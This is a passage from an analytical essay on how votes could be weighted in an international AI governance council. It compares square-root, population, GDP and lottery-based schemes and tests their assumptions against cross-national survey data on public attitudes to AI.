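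In that early stage, with a one-point national swing in each country, an American would have about 12 chances in 100 million of deciding an ordinary matter, three and a half times as many as in the ten-member council under population weights. Nobody else would have any influence on ordinary matters. On major decisions, the United States has a Banzhaf power of 36% and each other founder has 14%, so an American and a Japanese citizen would each have about 4 chances in 100 million, and a Dutch citizen about 30. People outside the nine founding countries, which contain about 9% of the world's population, would have no influence on major decisions either.

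The project would share some of its profits with the rest of the world by reserving 10% of the equity for countries in good standing. It would use the fixed-share-plus-population form, dividing half of the 10% equally and half by population. If all 184 other UN members qualified, India would get about 1% of the equity and Singapore 0.03%, which is seven to eight times as much per person for Singapore. But these countries would have little say even if the shares did carry votes, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board of governors.

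Forethought concedes the main objection, that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that this may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, when the likely alternative is one country deciding everything. The plan also restrains the United States in ways other than voting. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, each founder's leaders could switch off the data centres, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. These safeguards probably matter more than the votes, since losing a vote would not deter a government that had decided to seize the project.

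The reply assumes that the United States would refuse anything less than a majority, and the evidence for that is mixed. Forethought's survey tentatively suggests that the United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority because developing countries would not accept weighted votes. But the United States belongs to ITER, the international fusion project, where the European Union has about 45% of the votes, no other member has more than about 10%, and many decisions need unanimity. This suggests that a leading state may be content with a veto, at least when the stakes are lower than they would be with AGI. China also seems unlikely to join a project in which the United States has 52% of the votes. Forethought does want China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes that the United States would object.

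The United States has a veto in the International Monetary Fund without holding a majority of the votes. Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota, which reflects the size of its economy. The quota formula combines GDP with openness to trade and capital flows, the variability of those flows and currency reserves, and raises the result to the power 0.95. This narrows the gaps slightly, so a country whose total is 240 times another's gets a quota about 180 times as large. Equal "basic votes" for every member make up around 5% of all votes. Changing quotas or amending the rules takes 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block such changes alone.

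Developing countries have long complained that the Fund under-represents them, but this is hard to fix because the 85% rule lets the United States veto any change that would shrink its own share. A council that weighted votes by AI capability would face the same problem sooner, because a country's share of the world's AI chips can change a great deal within a few years. Countries that had fallen behind would have a strong incentive to keep the old weights.

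GDP is a steadier measure. A 2024 proposal would weight votes by both population and GDP. The table weights votes in the ten-member council by GDP alone, and then by an equal blend of GDP and population, with decisions made by simple majority. It uses rounded 2025 GDP and gives each member's vote share and Banzhaf power.

| Member | Weight by GDP | Power | Weight by GDP and population | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
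| United States | 41.9% | 88% | 25.2% | 48% |
| China | 26.6% | 12% | 30.9% | 52% |
| Germany | 6.8% | 10% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Japan | 5.9% | 9% | 4.5% | 2% |
| India | 5.6% | 9% | 21.0% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 5.5% | 8% | 3.6% | 1% |
| Brazil | 3.2% | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 1.9% | 3% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 1.8% | 3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Singapore | 0.8% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With GDP weights, the United States can pass a proposal with China or with a couple of middle-sized partners, while its opponents need nearly everyone else to win. China has four times Germany's weight but hardly more voting power. The blend gives the three largest members almost equal power and the other seven almost none, because two of the three can usually pass a decision together.

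An American would have about 43 times an Indian's influence under GDP weights and about four times under the blend. Indonesians would do worst under the blend, with a twentieth of an American's influence. The blend might still be easier to negotiate than either of its parts, because it would give the United States, China and India each about an even chance of being pivotal. The seven other governments would have to decide whether a seat with so little power was worth the obligations that came with it.

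### An assembly of citizens chosen by lot

In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a world citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its supporters share Penrose's wish for political equality but see no need to pursue it through governments.

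If the assembly drew its 1,001 members at random from the world's 8.2 billion people, everyone would have the same chance of selection, about 1.2 in 10 million. On average, India would have 177 members, China 172 and the United States 41. Singapore would usually have one member or none, and Dominica would have a member in about one of every 117 assemblies. No one would have to choose voting weights, because each member would cast one vote and the number of members from each country would, on average, be proportional to its population.

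The lottery also avoids the dispute about national swings, because no one first has to be pivotal in a national vote. A member is pivotal when the other 1,000 split evenly, and those 1,000 come from the same worldwide draw whichever country she is from. If Indians largely agree on some question, about 177 members will tend to vote alike, much as Indians would in a vote of the whole world. Unlike any system of state weights, the lottery therefore gives citizens equal influence without any assumption about how opinion is correlated.

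Each person's influence is very small. If all members voted by coin toss, each would be pivotal 2.5% of the time, so every person in the world would have about 3 chances in a billion of being drawn and then deciding the outcome. With a one-point worldwide swing, that chance falls to 2.6 in a billion, compared with 4.9 in a billion in a referendum of everyone on earth. Under realistic swings, the lottery reduces people's influence by only about half compared with a world referendum.

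A small random group can also have a majority on the wrong side. If the world were split 52 to 48 on a question, this would happen about one time in ten with 1,001 people and about one time in three with 100. Supporters would add that members are supposed to change their minds as they learn, so the result need not match what the public thought beforehand. The chances of taking part are also not quite equal in practice, since some people decline, cannot leave their work or families, or live under governments that would not let them speak freely. Organisers usually replace those who drop out with people of similar age, sex and region, which corrects for some of this.

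The most serious objection to such an assembly is that it has no authority over governments. After a citizens' assembly in Ireland recommended allowing abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and voters changed the constitution in 2018. No world parliament exists to do the same. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lot presented its recommendations on climate change at the UN conference in Glasgow, and governments were free to ignore them. An assembly on the pace of frontier AI would make requests of a handful of companies and mainly two governments, neither of which has agreed to listen.

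Supporters can reply that most General Assembly resolutions are not binding either, and that governments may find it harder to dismiss a recommendation from ordinary people, including their own citizens, than one from rival states. This is plausible, though it will work better where governments fear their voters. An assembly could also be attached to a council of states. If the council adopted a fixed fraction of the assembly's recommendations, everyone's influence would shrink by the same factor and remain equal. If the council picked the recommendations that suited its most powerful members, citizens would have equal influence only over what was proposed, and the council's weights would matter as much as before. A treaty could remedy this by requiring the council to vote on each recommendation within a set time and publish how every state voted. States would keep their votes, and the assembly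 would have some control over the agenda.

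## Whether a treaty should allow for actual patterns of opinion

The dispute between square-root weights and population weights is over one number, the probability that a country's citizens split evenly. Supporters of square-root weights argue that drafters should derive it from the voting rules alone, not from how people actually vote. Critics answer that voting rules contain no probabilities, so anyone who uses a probability is making a claim about voters.

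### Measurement without theory

The two sides debated this in the journal *European Union Politics*. *The Voting Power Approach: Measurement without theory* (Albert 2003) made two main objections to the theory that Penrose founded. One was that the theory predicts nothing about how anyone votes. Albert therefore classed it as a branch of probability theory that "can safely be ignored by political scientists".

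Albert's other objection concerned the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to expect one more than another. Penrose's followers use it to treat every division of the voters into yes and no as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a fair coin. Albert pointed out that one could apply the principle to the number of yes votes instead. Twenty voters can divide in 1,048,576 ways, but there are only 21 possible counts. A ten-ten split has a chance of 17.6% if all divisions are equally likely and 4.8% if all counts are. Albert called the choice a matter of taste. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, had already complained that such conclusions depend on how one divides the possible states of the world.

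The right weights depend on which assumption the treaty makes about how citizens vote. If every way of dividing a state's citizens into yes and no is equally likely, equal citizen influence requires each state's voting power to be proportional to the square root of its population, but if every number of yes votes is equally likely, it requires power proportional to population itself.

Felsenthal, Leech and colleagues (2003) replied three months later in a joint forum, *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, though its four contributors defended different things. In *The voting power approach*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) agreed that the theory is not empirical but denied that this was a fault. When the EU gave France and Italy equal votes, it could equalise only the part of their influence that comes from the voting rule, because influence in practice also depends on diplomacy and on what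 each government wants. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which does not promise equal results.

They also claimed one testable prediction, that an enlarged EU Council would get bogged down under the Treaty of Nice because so few of the possible divisions would pass a proposal. This would be a weak test of the theory because, by their own account, EU governments often negotiate until a majority exists and the vote is almost a formality. The share of proposals that pass is therefore little evidence of the share of possible divisions that would pass one.

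They replied to Albert's point about the counts that 20 voters can produce a unanimous yes in one way and a ten-ten split in 184,756, so someone who knew nothing about the voters would be irrational to bet on both outcomes at the same odds. They conceded that the principle produces contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but said it is safe with a finite number of indivisible ones.

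Albert had also objected to the premise that fair rules give every voter the same chance of being decisive. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares and few people call this unfair, and landowners, taxpayers or parents could claim a higher stake in politics. Felsenthal and Machover answered that their theory shows drafters how to distribute voting power equally, or unequally if they prefer, but lays down no principles of fairness. The demand for equal citizen influence therefore needs a separate justification.

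*The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (Leech 2003) uses cases that need no probabilities to defend measuring voting power. From 1958 Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the European Community's Council, and a decision needed 12. All the other members had even numbers of votes, so no group of them could cast exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference. Leech found the same thing among eight countries that shared a seat on the IMF's board. Spain, Mexico and Venezuela each had between 26,000 and 31,000 votes. Any two of them made a majority, so the five Central American members, with 9,301 votes between them, had no power.

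Leech also argued, without relying on the principle of insufficient reason, that one should count every possible division once because doing so respects each voter's sovereign right to choose yes or no. List (2003), in *The voting power approach*, agreed with Albert that the theory makes no falsifiable claims, but called it a theory of measurement. He compared power indices to indices of inequality, which summarise how incomes are distributed without explaining why. Albert (2004) replied in the journal's next issue, and the exchange ended there.

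Leech's examples are sound, and Albert's objections do not apply to them. Luxembourg had no power, regardless of what anyone thought about any proposal. But the square-root rule also depends on the chance of a tied vote within each country, which cannot be calculated from the voting rules alone. The share of possible divisions in which an Indian citizen would be pivotal equals her chance of being pivotal only if all divisions are equally likely. Gelman and colleagues made this point in a 2004 reply to Leech. Respect for each voter, they argued, does not oblige anyone to give every pattern of votes the same probability, because a model can treat all voters alike while neighbours still tend to vote the same way.

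### Two assumptions in one coin

Treating each vote as a fair coin toss assumes that voters decide independently and that each is equally likely to say yes or no (Bovens and Beisbart 2007). A drafter who does not know what proposals will come up has no reason to expect a yes from India rather than a no. This ignorance supports the assumption of equal chances but not of independence.

Suppose that 19 of Felsenthal and Machover's 20 voters have already said yes. If voters decide by tossing coins, the last one is still equally likely to say yes or no. If every possible number of yes votes was equally likely at the outset, she will say yes with a probability of 95%. Independence is therefore a strong claim, because it means we learn nothing about a person's vote from any number of her compatriots' votes. The betting test also seems to count against the coin-tossing model. Nearly everybody may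 agree on an unknown question, and a bookmaker who offered a million to one against a unanimous yes from 20 people would probably lose money before long.

Some theorists say that the proposals are random and the voters are not. Grimmett (2018), in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, finds this suggestion interesting but philosophically awkward. It makes it harder to believe that voters decide independently, because a proposal that appeals to one Dutch chip engineer probably appeals to her colleagues.

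Felsenthal and Machover also appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probabilities that assume the least beyond the information used. If drafters use no information about how people vote, the result is a model in which each vote is an independent toss of a fair coin. If they use only the average squared margin in national votes, the result is Kirsch's magnet model, in which compatriots influence each other. The principle does not determine which facts drafters should use.

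Felsenthal and Machover argue that a treaty should make no allowance for actual patterns of opinion. In *A Priori Voting Power* (2003) they ask its drafter to go behind a "veil of ignorance" and disregard voters' interests, alliances and preferences. On practical grounds, they add that nobody can foresee over decades which governments will side together, so treating all divisions of the vote as equally likely gives the best long-term estimate even of actual power.

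Changing preferences are a persuasive reason for a treaty to ignore actual patterns of opinion among governments, but a much less persuasive reason to ignore them among citizens. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the plain Banzhaf measure for the EU Council with three versions adjusted to empirical patterns. The averages of the adjusted versions converged towards the plain measure, which suggests that no lasting line-up of members dominated. Citizens' preferences also change, but the votes of people in the same country kept moving together throughout the century of elections that Gelman and colleagues examined.

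Kurz, Maaser and colleagues (2014), in *Mostly Sunny*, would let the drafter assume this tendency behind the veil too. They argue that when a union cannot redraw its members' borders to make them equal in size, the reason is usually something like a separate language, religion or regional identity, which also makes people within a border more alike than people across it. The drafter can then assume a national swing of the same size σ in every country. She treats yes and no alike, all countries alike and all citizens alike, and she need not know σ because it cancels out. The assumption is still empirical, since σ must be much larger than the random variation in individual votes and must not shrink much as countries grow.

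A drafter who is unsure about σ can average over its possible values. Suppose she thinks it 99% likely that σ is 5 points in every country and 1% likely that citizens vote independently, as if tossing coins. Equal influence then requires India to have 21 times Singapore's power, close to the 15.5 of the square-root rule and far from the 242 of the population rule. Ties in India are about 3,800 times as common under coin tosses, so even a 1% chance of independence dominates the average. This support for the square-root rule depends on giving 1% probability to exact independence, which is only one value on a continuous scale. If σ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5 points, India needs 167 times Singapore's power, which corresponds to voting power proportional to population^0.93.

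### Extra votes for lopsided countries

Countries that lean one way are a harder case for a treaty meant to reflect actual opinion. Suppose that British opinion on the council's proposals averages 60% yes, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An even split is then two standard deviations from the average, where the bell curve has e⁻², or 13.5%, of its peak height. A British citizen's chance of being pivotal at home is therefore about one seventh of what it would be if opinion averaged 50%. To make up for this, Britain would need 7.4 times the power, as if it had 510 million people, which would put it ahead of the United States. If the standard deviation were only one point, Britain would need about 5 × 10²¹ times the power, which no voting system could provide.

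Britain would receive these extra votes because its citizens agree. Its government could gain more of them by campaigning for consensus at home, and would lose them if a public debate divided the country. Britons might agree about safety testing and split over chip exports, so the weights would have to change with the subject. Not knowing which way opinion leans doesn't help, because ties are just as rare when British support is equally likely to centre on 40% or 60% as when it is known to centre on one of them.

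Leech objects to a similar kind of tailoring, in which a council bases votes on actual behaviour. It might give France fewer votes because France tends to side with Germany, and Britain more because Britain tends to vote independently. He thinks this would look arbitrary and would not show how many votes new members should get. But few critics of the coin-toss model want tailored weights. Gelman and colleagues, who would not compensate a state for consistently leaning one way, accept rules that don't depend on particular elections, and ask only that such rules fit the real world on average.

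The two camps disagree less here than their tone suggests. Leech wants weights to rest on principles that apply equally to all countries and citizens, and assuming an equal swing in every country meets that standard. So does the 0.9-power rule, since it uses no fact about a country except its size. Measuring each country's swing separately would not, because if Brazilian opinion swung twice as widely as Japanese opinion, Brazilians would get twice as much power per head.

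### Influence and getting one's way

If British opinion is lopsided, citizens are rarely pivotal at home, but they agree with the national majority 60% of the time on average, compared with 54% if opinion centres on an even split. Whether they have too little influence depends on whether influence means being pivotal or agreeing with the majority.

Grimmett distinguishes two definitions of a voter's influence. Her absolute influence, which Penrose and his successors measure, is her chance of being pivotal. Her conditional influence is the chance that a proposal passes when she votes yes, minus the chance that it passes when she votes no. Conditional influence measures how well her vote predicts the outcome, whether or not her vote affects it.

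Absolute and conditional influence can differ even among three citizens who decide by majority. If they vote by tossing coins, the other two disagree half the time, so each citizen's absolute influence is 50%. A proposal passes 75% of the time when she votes yes and 25% when she votes no, so her conditional influence is also 50%. Suppose instead that each citizen independently votes yes with a probability of 90% on popular proposals and 10% on unpopular ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. The other two then disagree only 18% of the time, so her absolute influence falls to 18%. But her yes vote is good evidence that the proposal is popular, and it passes 91% of the time when she votes yes and 9% when she votes no, so her conditional influence rises to 82%.

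| How the three citizens vote | Absolute influence | Conditional influence | Chance of getting her way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Popular and unpopular proposals | 18% | 82% | 91% |
| Always all the same way | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is a problem for anyone who wants to extend Penrose's measure to voters who are not independent, because all three citizens have a vote but none of them is ever pivotal. Machover, long a defender of the a priori approach, set out the general problem in a 2007 note, *Discussion topic*. Beisbart's *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes* (2007) reports Machover's objection that pivot probability gives the wrong answer in such cases, and proposes a hierarchy of powers to describe a voter's influence more finely. Abizadeh's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* recommends a Recursive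 Measure, which allows for partial decisiveness.

In a large country, absolute and conditional influence can differ greatly. Grimmett shows that if votes are coin tosses, both shrink as 1/√N, where N is the population. If the chance of a yes vote is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, absolute influence is 1/N and conditional influence stays near one half. If that chance is either one third or two thirds, absolute influence falls exponentially with population, while conditional influence approaches one third.

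Conditional influence also connects two results that Penrose left separate, the chance of a tie at home and the typical size of a national majority. Grimmett proves that the average margin in a vote equals the sum of all the voters' conditional influences, so Penrose's argument from margins gives a state a weight of N times each citizen's conditional influence. With a one-point swing, conditional influence at home is 1.6% in every country, so weights are again proportional to population. Absolute and conditional influence lead to the same weights whenever national swings follow bell curves centred on an even split. They lead to different results for the lopsided Britain, which would need 7.4 times the power to equalise absolute influence but only 2.5 times the weight by Grimmett's formula.

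Grimmett does not say which definition is correct. He suggests using absolute influence to ask whether one person, choosing freely and independently of everyone else, could change the result. Conditional influence suits someone who wants to learn about other votes from one person's vote, but it shows very little about that person's power.

Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2006), in *Success Versus Decisiveness*, would judge voting rules by success, the chance of getting the outcome one voted for. If a voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, her success is one half plus half her conditional influence, as the last column of the table shows. Otherwise this relation can fail. Under a rule that passes nothing, someone who opposes nine proposals in ten gets the outcome she voted for 90% of the time, although her vote neither affects nor predicts anything. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in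 *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, agree with Albert that any measure of success or decisiveness needs two inputs, the voting rule and a probability distribution for how people vote.

In a council of states, the choice between pivotality and success completely changes the best rule. If countries vote independently of one another, a citizen's conditional influence on the council's decision is her conditional influence at home multiplied by her state's Banzhaf power. If national swings are also the same size, conditional influence at home is the same in every country, so citizens are equally successful only if their states have equal power. The table gives the distribution of power for the two equality aims, and the distribution of weights under simple majority for the last aim.

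| Aim | Citizens toss coins | Equal national swings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chance of being pivotal | square root | population |
| Equal chance of getting one's way | square root | one state, one vote |
| Highest average chance of getting one's way | square root | population |

The square-root rule serves all three aims if citizens vote independently and at random, which may explain part of its appeal. If national opinion swings, drafters have to choose among the aims. In the ten-member council with a 5-point swing, one state, one vote would let every citizen get her way 51.0% of the time. Population weights raise the average to 51.6%, but an Indian gets her way 52.1% of the time and a Singaporean 50.01%, hardly better than if her country had no vote. A defender of sovereign equality could therefore claim that one state, one vote treats both states and citizens equally.

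Success is a flawed standard because it includes luck. If Singaporeans always agreed with the council's majority, they would get their way every time without casting a vote. Equalising success would then mean taking votes from countries whose opinions are popular and giving them to countries whose opinions are unusual, which is as arbitrary as rewarding a country for having lopsided opinion.

### What evidence could settle

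Repeated surveys or votes on the same questions in large and small countries could show whether citizens' opinions vary independently, like coin tosses. If Indian opinion swung about one fifteenth as widely as Singaporean opinion, the square-root rule would equalise citizens' chances of being pivotal, whether or not one accepted the veil-of-ignorance argument for it.

Data cannot show whether a treaty should equalise people's chances of being pivotal or of getting their way, whether it should count citizens at all, or how much a drafter should be allowed to know about particular countries. Experiments can show at most what people prefer. Kurz and colleagues report first evidence from Weber (2014) that participants favoured systems with Shapley values proportional to group size over systems closer to the square-root rule, more strongly than concern for outcomes could explain. A drafter could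 treat that as a reason to choose population weights, or as a sign that the participants had not understood Penrose's argument.

One can still defend the square root on principle by holding, with Leech, that every possible division should count once. Election results cannot refute that position. But its defenders can no longer promise that an Indian and a Singaporean will have the same chance of deciding an outcome, which was Penrose's reason for proposing the rule.

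## How far opinion on AI moves by country

Population weights give citizens equal influence only if opinion swings about as widely in large countries as in small ones. Election results support this assumption, but most are from the United States and all are from contests between parties. Several pollsters now ask the same questions about AI in 20 or more countries, so the assumption can be checked on the subject the council would deal with.

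The largest of these surveys is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each. Fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives results by country from national samples in 25 countries in spring 2025. The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly AI Monitor and a separate survey for Google.

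### One question at a time

No survey covers all ten members of the imaginary council, but three questions cover most of them. Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that "Regulation of AI [specific application] is needed", filling in AI in general, generative AI, or AI in healthcare or in hiring and personnel work. The Google–Ipsos survey, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation. Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

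| Member | Regulation is needed | Regulation over innovation | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 48% | 54% | 19% |
| China | 64% | – | – |
| United States | 72% | 44% | 50% |
| Indonesia | – | – | 32% |
| Brazil | 67% | 38% | 48% |
| Japan | 69% | 33% | 28% |
| Germany | 71% | 37% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 80% | 46% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 76% | – | 34% |
| Singapore | 68% | 47% | – |
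| Standard deviation (points) | 9.0 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

(Some figures in the first column may be off by a point or two.)

If each citizen's vote were an independent coin toss, the share voting yes in a country of N citizens would have a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), which is 0.02 percentage points for Singapore and about 0.001 for India. The actual spread across countries on whether regulation is needed is 9 points, more than 400 times the Singaporean figure. Sampling 1,000 people per country adds an error of about 1.5 points, but removing that error only lowers the spread to 8.9 points.

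This does not yet refute the square-root rule, because the table compares many countries on a single issue, while the national swing σ measures how much one country's opinion moves from issue to issue. If 60% of one country's citizens said yes to every proposal and 40% of another's did, the two would differ by 20 points on each question, but neither would swing at all. The spread on one question combines lasting differences between countries with the swings that affect the chance of a tie.

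India's answers suggest that the table reflects more than lasting national leans. India has the lowest share of people who say that regulation is needed, about 20 points below the members' average, but the highest share who would put regulation ahead of innovation, 11 points above the average. A lasting lean for or against regulation could not explain both. Measuring the swing itself requires several questions with the same wording and the same possible answers.

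### The same question about three governments

Pew asked the same people how much they trusted each of the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Americans were judging their own government in one case, so the figures below exclude them and cover the other 24 countries. The figures count "a lot" and "some" trust as a yes, and leave out people who gave no opinion.

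Each country's answers vary for three reasons. Some populations are more trusting of everybody, some governments are more trusted everywhere, and the rest is particular to one country and one question. To isolate the last part, subtract the country's own average from each answer, then subtract the amount by which the question's average differs from the overall average. For India this gives:

| | United States | European Union | China | Average |
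| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indians who trust it | 79% | 64% | 35% | 59% |
| Average of the 24 countries | 49% | 60% | 38% | 49% |
| Remainder for India (points) | +20 | −7 | −13 | |

The remainders for all 24 countries have a standard deviation of 14 points, which is an estimate of the national swing. The worldwide swing, estimated from the differences between the three averages in the second row, is about 11 points.

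A national swing of 14 points is probably too high for most of an AI council's decisions. Among people with an opinion, 9% of Japanese and 88% of Nigerians trust China to regulate AI, but the reasons for that gap have little to do with AI. Germans and Dutch people were partly judging their own institutions when they answered about the EU. A proposal on how to test models would presumably divide countries less, but some proposals, such as letting Chinese or American inspectors into other countries' data centres, would bring out these same loyalties.

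### Two years of change in 17 countries

Gillespie and colleagues also asked people in 17 countries the same questions in 2022 and 2024, before and after ChatGPT made AI familiar. The study reports average scores on five- or seven-point scales, so the next table converts the changes into percentages of the scale's length. The middle column gives the average change across the 17 countries, and the last column gives the spread of individual countries' changes around that average.

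| Measure | Average change | Scatter between countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry about AI | +8.2 | 5.1 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | −5.7 | 2.9 |
| Willingness to rely on AI | −5.2 | 3.5 |
| Concern about risks | +4.6 | 3.7 |
| Trustworthiness of AI | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Adequacy of current safeguards | −1.4 | 4.4 |

(A seventh measure, on what organisations could do to earn trust, is left out because the study's text and its table disagree about Brazil.)

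Worry about AI rose in 16 of the 17 countries and fell only in China, and no country came to see AI as more trustworthy. Across all six measures, the typical worldwide change was 5.3% of the scale, and each country's change typically differed from that by 3.7%. Sampling and rounding alone would produce a scatter of about 1.4%, so most of the difference between countries is real.

These percentages must be converted to yes-shares. Where Gillespie and colleagues give both figures, a change of 1% of the scale usually went with a change of just under two points in the share of people agreeing. In India, for example, the average score fell by 10% of the scale, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 72% to 55%. By that conversion, the national swing was about 6 points and the worldwide swing about 9. Both may be somewhat high as estimates of σ and ω, because the difference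 between two readings varies more than either reading does.

A more serious limit on the worldwide estimate is that the six measures overlap a good deal, since people who worry more about AI also trust it less, and all cover the same two-year period, which included a very unusual event. According to Stanford HAI, Ipsos's yearly surveys found that the share of people who said AI products made them nervous was 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, though the list of countries changed over the years. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also finds that attitudes have shifted little since the 2023 jump. Worldwide opinion on AI seems to move in occasional jumps, so an average over quiet years would give a much smaller ω than one that included 2023.

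National opinion kept moving even when worldwide opinion changed little. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points in India, the largest rise among the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, compared with 2 or 3 points worldwide. It would be wrong to estimate σ from the most extreme case, but a rise this large in India is some evidence against the view that differences within a very large country cancel out.

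Gillespie and colleagues found no worldwide change in the share of people who think AI regulation is needed, which was 71% in both years. Views on whether current safeguards are adequate also changed little worldwide, but countries moved in different directions. South Korea rose by 10% of the scale, and Germany fell by nearly 7%. On these two measures, the closest to a council's business, opinion in these years either moved little or moved more within individual countries than worldwide.

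### Do larger countries move less?

The square-root rule equalises citizens' influence only if national swings shrink as 1/√N, so India's should be about one fifteenth of Singapore's. The next table gives each council member's swing, measured by the scatter of its remainders in the two exercises above.

| Member | Trust in three governments (points) | Change from 2022 to 2024 (% of scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
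| India | 18 | 2.8 |
| China | – | 6.5 |
| United States | – | 1.5 |
| Indonesia | 15 | – |
| Brazil | 15 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 21 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 17 | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | 14 | 3.9 |
| Singapore | – | 3.0 |

India's swing between 2022 and 2024 was almost the same as Singapore's. China's was the largest in the table, and America's was so small that sampling error could account for it. Each figure rests on three or six answers, so no single one deserves much weight.

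Grouping the countries by population gives a steadier comparison. Among Pew's 24 countries, the swing averages 14 points in the eight smallest, 12 in the middle eight and 16 in the eight largest. The largest eight are typically about 11 times as populous as the smallest eight, so under the square-root assumption they should have swung by about 4 points. Among the 17 countries followed over time, the swing is 3.6% of the scale in both the six smallest and the middle five, and 4.0% in the six largest. The square-root assumption would give about 1.5% for the largest six, nearly all of it sampling error. China raises the 4.0% figure considerably, but it is still 3.3% without China.

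A single curve fitted to the 17 countries, with swing proportional to a power of population, has an exponent of −0.01 with a standard error of 0.05. The surveys therefore rule out the −0.5 that the square-root rule requires. They can't really rule out the −0.1 to −0.16 suggested by the election data, particularly since sampling error inflates the smallest swings and so hides some of the decline in swing with population.

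### Differences within the United States

Regional opinions in a large country could still cancel each other out if they moved separately. The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) has data that can be used to examine this in the United States, where nearly 21,000 people said whether they were more worried that federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, or were not sure.

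In all 50 states, more people feared too little AI regulation than too much. Nationally the split was 41% to 27%, with the rest unsure. In the 39 states whose figures Stanford HAI prints, the share who feared too little regulation ran from 34% in Mississippi to 48% in Missouri and Washington, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With around 420 respondents in an average state, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Subtracting its variance leaves a real standard deviation of about 2.6 points between states.

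American states differ much less than countries do, even though some are as populous as a middle-sized country. California stood at 39% and Texas at 37%. One would expect this if Americans mostly respond to the same national debate, and it leaves little regional variation to cancel out.

The American swing would be smallest if nothing moved the whole country and all of the 2.6 points came from separate swings in each state, an assumption that favors the square-root rule. Because the states are so unequal in size, their swings would average out like those of about 22 equal states, and national opinion would still swing by 2.6/√22, or roughly half a point. Coin tosses by 340 million people would produce a swing of less than 0.003 points.

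No one has yet done comparable work for India and China, the two countries that affect the result most. A sample of 1,000 Indians averages fewer than 30 people per state or territory, far too few to show whether opinion in Kerala and Uttar Pradesh moves together. India has more languages and stronger regional parties than the United States, so its regions may well be less alike.

### Which countries move together

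Ipsos finds people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In its 2025 survey of 30 countries, excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, and trust in one's own government to regulate AI ranged from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues group countries by income instead. They find that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The two groups are almost equally concerned about the risks (78% and 79%), so they differ mainly in how much they expect to gain.

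The same countries have topped Ipsos's rankings for several years running, so most of this pattern is a lasting lean and is little help in estimating σ. But regions also moved differently between 2022 and 2024, when worry rose by an average of 10% of the scale in the six European countries that Gillespie and colleagues followed and by 4% in the five Asian ones. A model with one worldwide swing and a separate swing for each country leaves out these regional differences. If Europeans tend to shift together, the Dutch and German votes in a council carry some of the same information.

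Most Americans think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Australians hold a similar view. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), 66% of women and 59% of men said the introduction of AI was moving too fast, rather than too slow or at about the right pace. The two countries share a language and much of their news, so their agreement is weak evidence that people worldwide think the same.

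### How far to trust the surveys

The online samples are the biggest problem. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 87% of Indian respondents had a university degree, compared with 31% of German respondents. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than their countries' populations. The differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, which is reassuring about the averages but doesn't show how the opinions of people the survey missed would have changed.

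Pew's national samples show how many such people there may be. In India, 35% of respondents said they had heard nothing at all about AI, and another 19% gave no answer. In Indonesia 43% had heard nothing, and in the Netherlands 10%. If connected, educated people are a third of India's population and the opinions of the rest did not move at all, India's true swing would be a third of the measured one. Its fair power would then fall from 242 times Singapore's to about 81 times, which corresponds to population raised to the power 0.8 and is still far above the 15.5 times of the square-root rule. The correction could also go the other way. People who know nothing about a proposal may follow a party or a national leader, and so move together more than connected, educated people do.

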